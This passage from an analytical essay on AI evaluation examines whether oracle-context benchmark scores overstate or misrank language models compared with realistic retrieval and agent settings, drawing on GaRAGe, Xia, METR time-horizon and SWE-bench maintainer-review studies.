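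All 18 models did worse on the damaged passages than on the originals, by 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points. Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model, had the largest drop. It answered 75.8% of the questions correctly with the original passages, close to the best score of 80.1%, but replied "unknown" to only 7.4% of the unanswerable ones. Since every model lost at least 13.6 points, none can have scored above 66.5% on the damaged passages. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped, but the best score was still only 71.8%.

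An oracle benchmark doesn't penalize a model that never declines, because every question has an answer. In use, some questions won't. If a share $u$ of the questions is unanswerable, a system that answers a fraction $a$ of the others correctly and correctly declines a fraction $d$ of the unanswerable ones has an overall success rate of

$$S=(1-u)\,a+u\,d$$

On an oracle benchmark, where $u=0$, Phi-3-medium, with $a=0.758$ and $d=0.074$, beats an imaginary model with $a=0.70$ and $d=0.60$. The imaginary model overtakes it once about 10% of the questions are unanswerable, and in GaRAGe the share is 18%. This formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a false answer does more harm than an unnecessary refusal, the imaginary model could overtake Phi-3-medium at an even smaller share.

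Ming and colleagues also tested 1,500 questions with conflicting sources. They joined each original passage to a rewritten one that supported a different answer, and told the models to reply "conflict" if they found more than one answer. The GPT-4 models did so for 89.35% of the questions on average, and the Phi-3 models for only 5.8%. Most models could answer from either passage alone. Command R, for instance, answered 81% of the questions correctly with only the original passage and 88% with only the rewritten one.

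This tests whether a model notices a conflict between documents, but resolving the conflict also requires deciding which document to follow. In an example about the novel *Life of Pi*, one document names the tiger Richard Parker and the other names it William Shakespeare. A model that answers "Richard Parker" gets no credit, although the name is correct.

Warning a model about bad contexts can also make it less accurate on normal ones. When Ming and colleagues added the instruction about conflicts to questions with normal passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. An oracle test without such an instruction doesn't measure this loss, which a system in real use may have to accept.

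The models in both benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better. The results are still good evidence that a model can be strong at answering from evidence and very weak at recognizing when the evidence is missing.

### Do oracle scores rank models correctly?

Even if an oracle score overstates how well a system would do in use, it might still show which model to choose. To check this, we can rank the same models under two conditions and calculate Spearman's rank correlation. With $n$ models and a difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of model $i$,

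$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical orders give 1, and opposite orders give −1. The table compares the order under oracle context with the order under more realistic conditions, using scores from earlier sections and taking the rest from Xia.

| Tasks | Models | Full context | Retrieval or search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean theorems (VeriSoftBench) | 4 | 1.0 | not tested |
| Questions about PDFs (VELD-QA) | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
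| Bug fixes (SWE-bench, 2023) | 4 | not tested | 0.8 |
| Synthetic questions (Xia) | 5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| HotpotQA (Xia) | 5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (Xia) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Simulated company (HERB) | 4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

These figures are rough because each row covers so few models. Five models ranked at random would produce a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The perfect agreement on VeriSoftBench is also unsurprising, because the four systems' scores with oracle context range from about 6% to 41%, and almost any reasonable test would put them in the same order.

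Xia points out that a strong oracle score doesn't guarantee good use of full context. Among the first three models in the study, Qwen2.5-14B had the lowest oracle score on the synthetic questions but recovered the most with full context. This pattern disappeared when Xia added Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-Small3.1-24B, which both had perfect oracle scores and recovered more than any of the first three.

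The bigger problem on those questions is that the oracle test was too easy. Four of the five models scored between 0.990 and 1.000 with oracle context, while the same four ranged from 0.514 to 0.729 with full context. Truncated inputs may explain some of the full-context spread, but the oracle scores are still too close together to rank the four models.

The one negative correlation comes from the only row in which the models chose their own searches. In the simulated company, GPT-4o was the worst of the four models when given the gold evidence and the best at searching. Similarly, in *SWE-Opt*, Gemini 3.1 Flash produced the fewest correct patches of three models when given the oracle files and the most when run as an agent. The agent could also run its code, so searching may not be the reason. Still, it makes sense that oracle scores would rank models least accurately when the models differ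 in search ability, which the test doesn't measure.

The studies with more models compare slightly different things. Ming and colleagues report that, across their 18 models, a high score on the original passages was not associated with a high score on the unanswerable ones. In Sorodoc and colleagues' study, the correlation between adequate answers and correct refusals is about 0.4 across 11 models, which could easily be due to chance.

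Sorodoc and colleagues also sorted their questions into three groups by how many of the passages were relevant. For the five models they compared, the share of adequate answers that relied only on relevant passages fell sharply when fewer passages were relevant, from 75.3% to 43.9% for Nova Pro. The ranking hardly changed, with Nova Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash in the top two places and Claude 3.5 Sonnet last in every group. The groups contain different questions, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but noisy passages seem to change the ranking less than the need to decline does.

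*RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes in companies, checks its ranking properly by comparing 12 models' ranks on the benchmark with their ranks at predicting real changes. The correlation is 0.92, with an interval of 0.50 to 0.92, and it falls to 0.73 when two changes at US banks are excluded. Most models moved by at most one place, but one fell from second to fifth because the scores in the middle were close. A similar study of oracle contexts would need at least 12 models, each tested both with the gold evidence and with the search system it would have in deployment.

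### Self-contained tasks

Benchmark makers also narrow the job by writing self-contained tasks, which don't require knowledge of a project's history or a conversation with a colleague. These tasks differ from an oracle context because the agent may still have to search the files it receives, but someone has already made sure that the files and instructions contain what the agent needs.

METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI agents, uses such tasks to estimate time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks as self-contained and well specified, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with the code. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee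 or freelancer could finish in two hours, though someone who knew the project might need much less time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the time-horizon measure, includes a small experiment with issues from one of METR's own code repositories. According to the blog post *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, outside contractors were 5 to 18 times slower on these issues than the usual maintainers, so two hours of a contractor's work would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes. The models' results matched their time horizons only when task lengths were based on the contractors' times.

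Time horizons can still be a good measure of progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports three checks of external validity, which found little evidence of slower progress on somewhat more realistic tasks. The paper doesn't rule out slower progress on the full range of a software engineer's work. A later note by one of its main authors (METR, 2026) warns against assuming that a model can be given every task shorter than its time horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Projects that take people months also usually involve collaboration, which the benchmark leaves out.

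Another METR study from 2026 compared benchmark scores with the judgment of people who maintain the software. METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 fixes by AI agents as if deciding whether to accept them. The fixes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix, and METR told them not to penalize missing tests.

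The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. The automated test scores were still 24.2 points higher on average than the adjusted approval rates, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

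METR's result shows a gap between benchmark score and usefulness, but it doesn't show that missing context caused it. The agents had the whole repository, so this was not an oracle-context test. They may have lacked unwritten knowledge of what the maintainers wanted, but they also had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human developer normally would, and METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. To isolate the effect of context, METR could give some agents the project's style rules and past review comments, and check whether the maintainers accepted more of their fixes.

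### The case for isolated tests

A realistic test also has validity problems. A model that fails with full context may have overlooked the evidence, confused it with something similar, or reasoned badly. Sorodoc and colleagues similarly criticize tests that score only a system's final answer, because such scores combine the model's skill at writing queries with its skill at answering.

Bean and colleagues recommend removing or controlling for any skill that a benchmark isn't meant to measure. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems meant to test reasoning, they suggest that models could give the answer as an expression for the scoring program to evaluate, so that a slip in arithmetic wouldn't count as bad reasoning. An oracle context similarly removes search from a reading test. They also recommend measuring each part of a complex ability separately, so someone who removes search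 from a reading test should test it elsewhere before making claims about the whole task.

Results with retrieved context also depend on the search method. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Gemma3-12B's F1 was 0.142 lower with the three chunks from Xia's keyword search than with full context. With 16 chunks from a dense retriever, it was only 0.055 lower. The ranking of the models also changed, with Qwen3-14B slightly ahead of Gemma under the keyword search (0.400 to 0.395) and slightly behind under the dense one (0.469 to 0.482). These small differences between the models may be noise, but a benchmark that used only one of the searches would have shown only one of the rankings.

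A fixed search also becomes outdated. SWE-bench's BM25 setting was a reasonable imitation of a working system in 2023, but today's coding agents search repositories themselves. The oracle setting still tests the same task, because the files that a fix changed remain the same. But an oracle benchmark also needs replacing eventually, because it can become too easy and models may have seen the answers in training.

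GaRAGe is a useful compromise because it gives every model the same passages, so differences between searches can't affect the comparison, but still includes the irrelevant and outdated text that a search returns. However, the passages reflect one search system at one time.

### When to trust the oracle result

An oracle result is appropriate for measuring how well a model uses evidence. Xin and colleagues present VeriSoftBench's curated context this way, as a diagnostic condition that is "not representative of deployment". Oracle tests can also be close to real use if users supply the right material themselves, for example if a tenant pastes her lease and the house rules into a chat window and asks about her dog. But some tenants will paste an old lease or forget the rules, so the agency should include incomplete and conflicting documents in its trial.

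A low oracle score can be especially informative. Even when given the gold paragraph, the models that Koneru and colleagues tested extracted statistical results with an F1 of only 0.47 to 0.55, so better search alone is unlikely to make such a system reliable.

Oracle-context scores are too high when a system has to find its own evidence, when some requests have no answer, or when the selected context reveals part of the solution. The error can be small for a strong model with good search. In the PDF tests, Claude Opus 5.5's scores with the oracle pages and with the top three search results differed by about 7 points.

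An oracle-context score is too low when the annotators left out something useful or when the real system can do more than answer once. VeriSoftBench's curated context leaves out the lemmas that come before a theorem in the same file, even those that the known proof uses. In *SWE-Opt*, all three models wrote more correct patches as agents that could run their code than from a single prompt with the oracle files.
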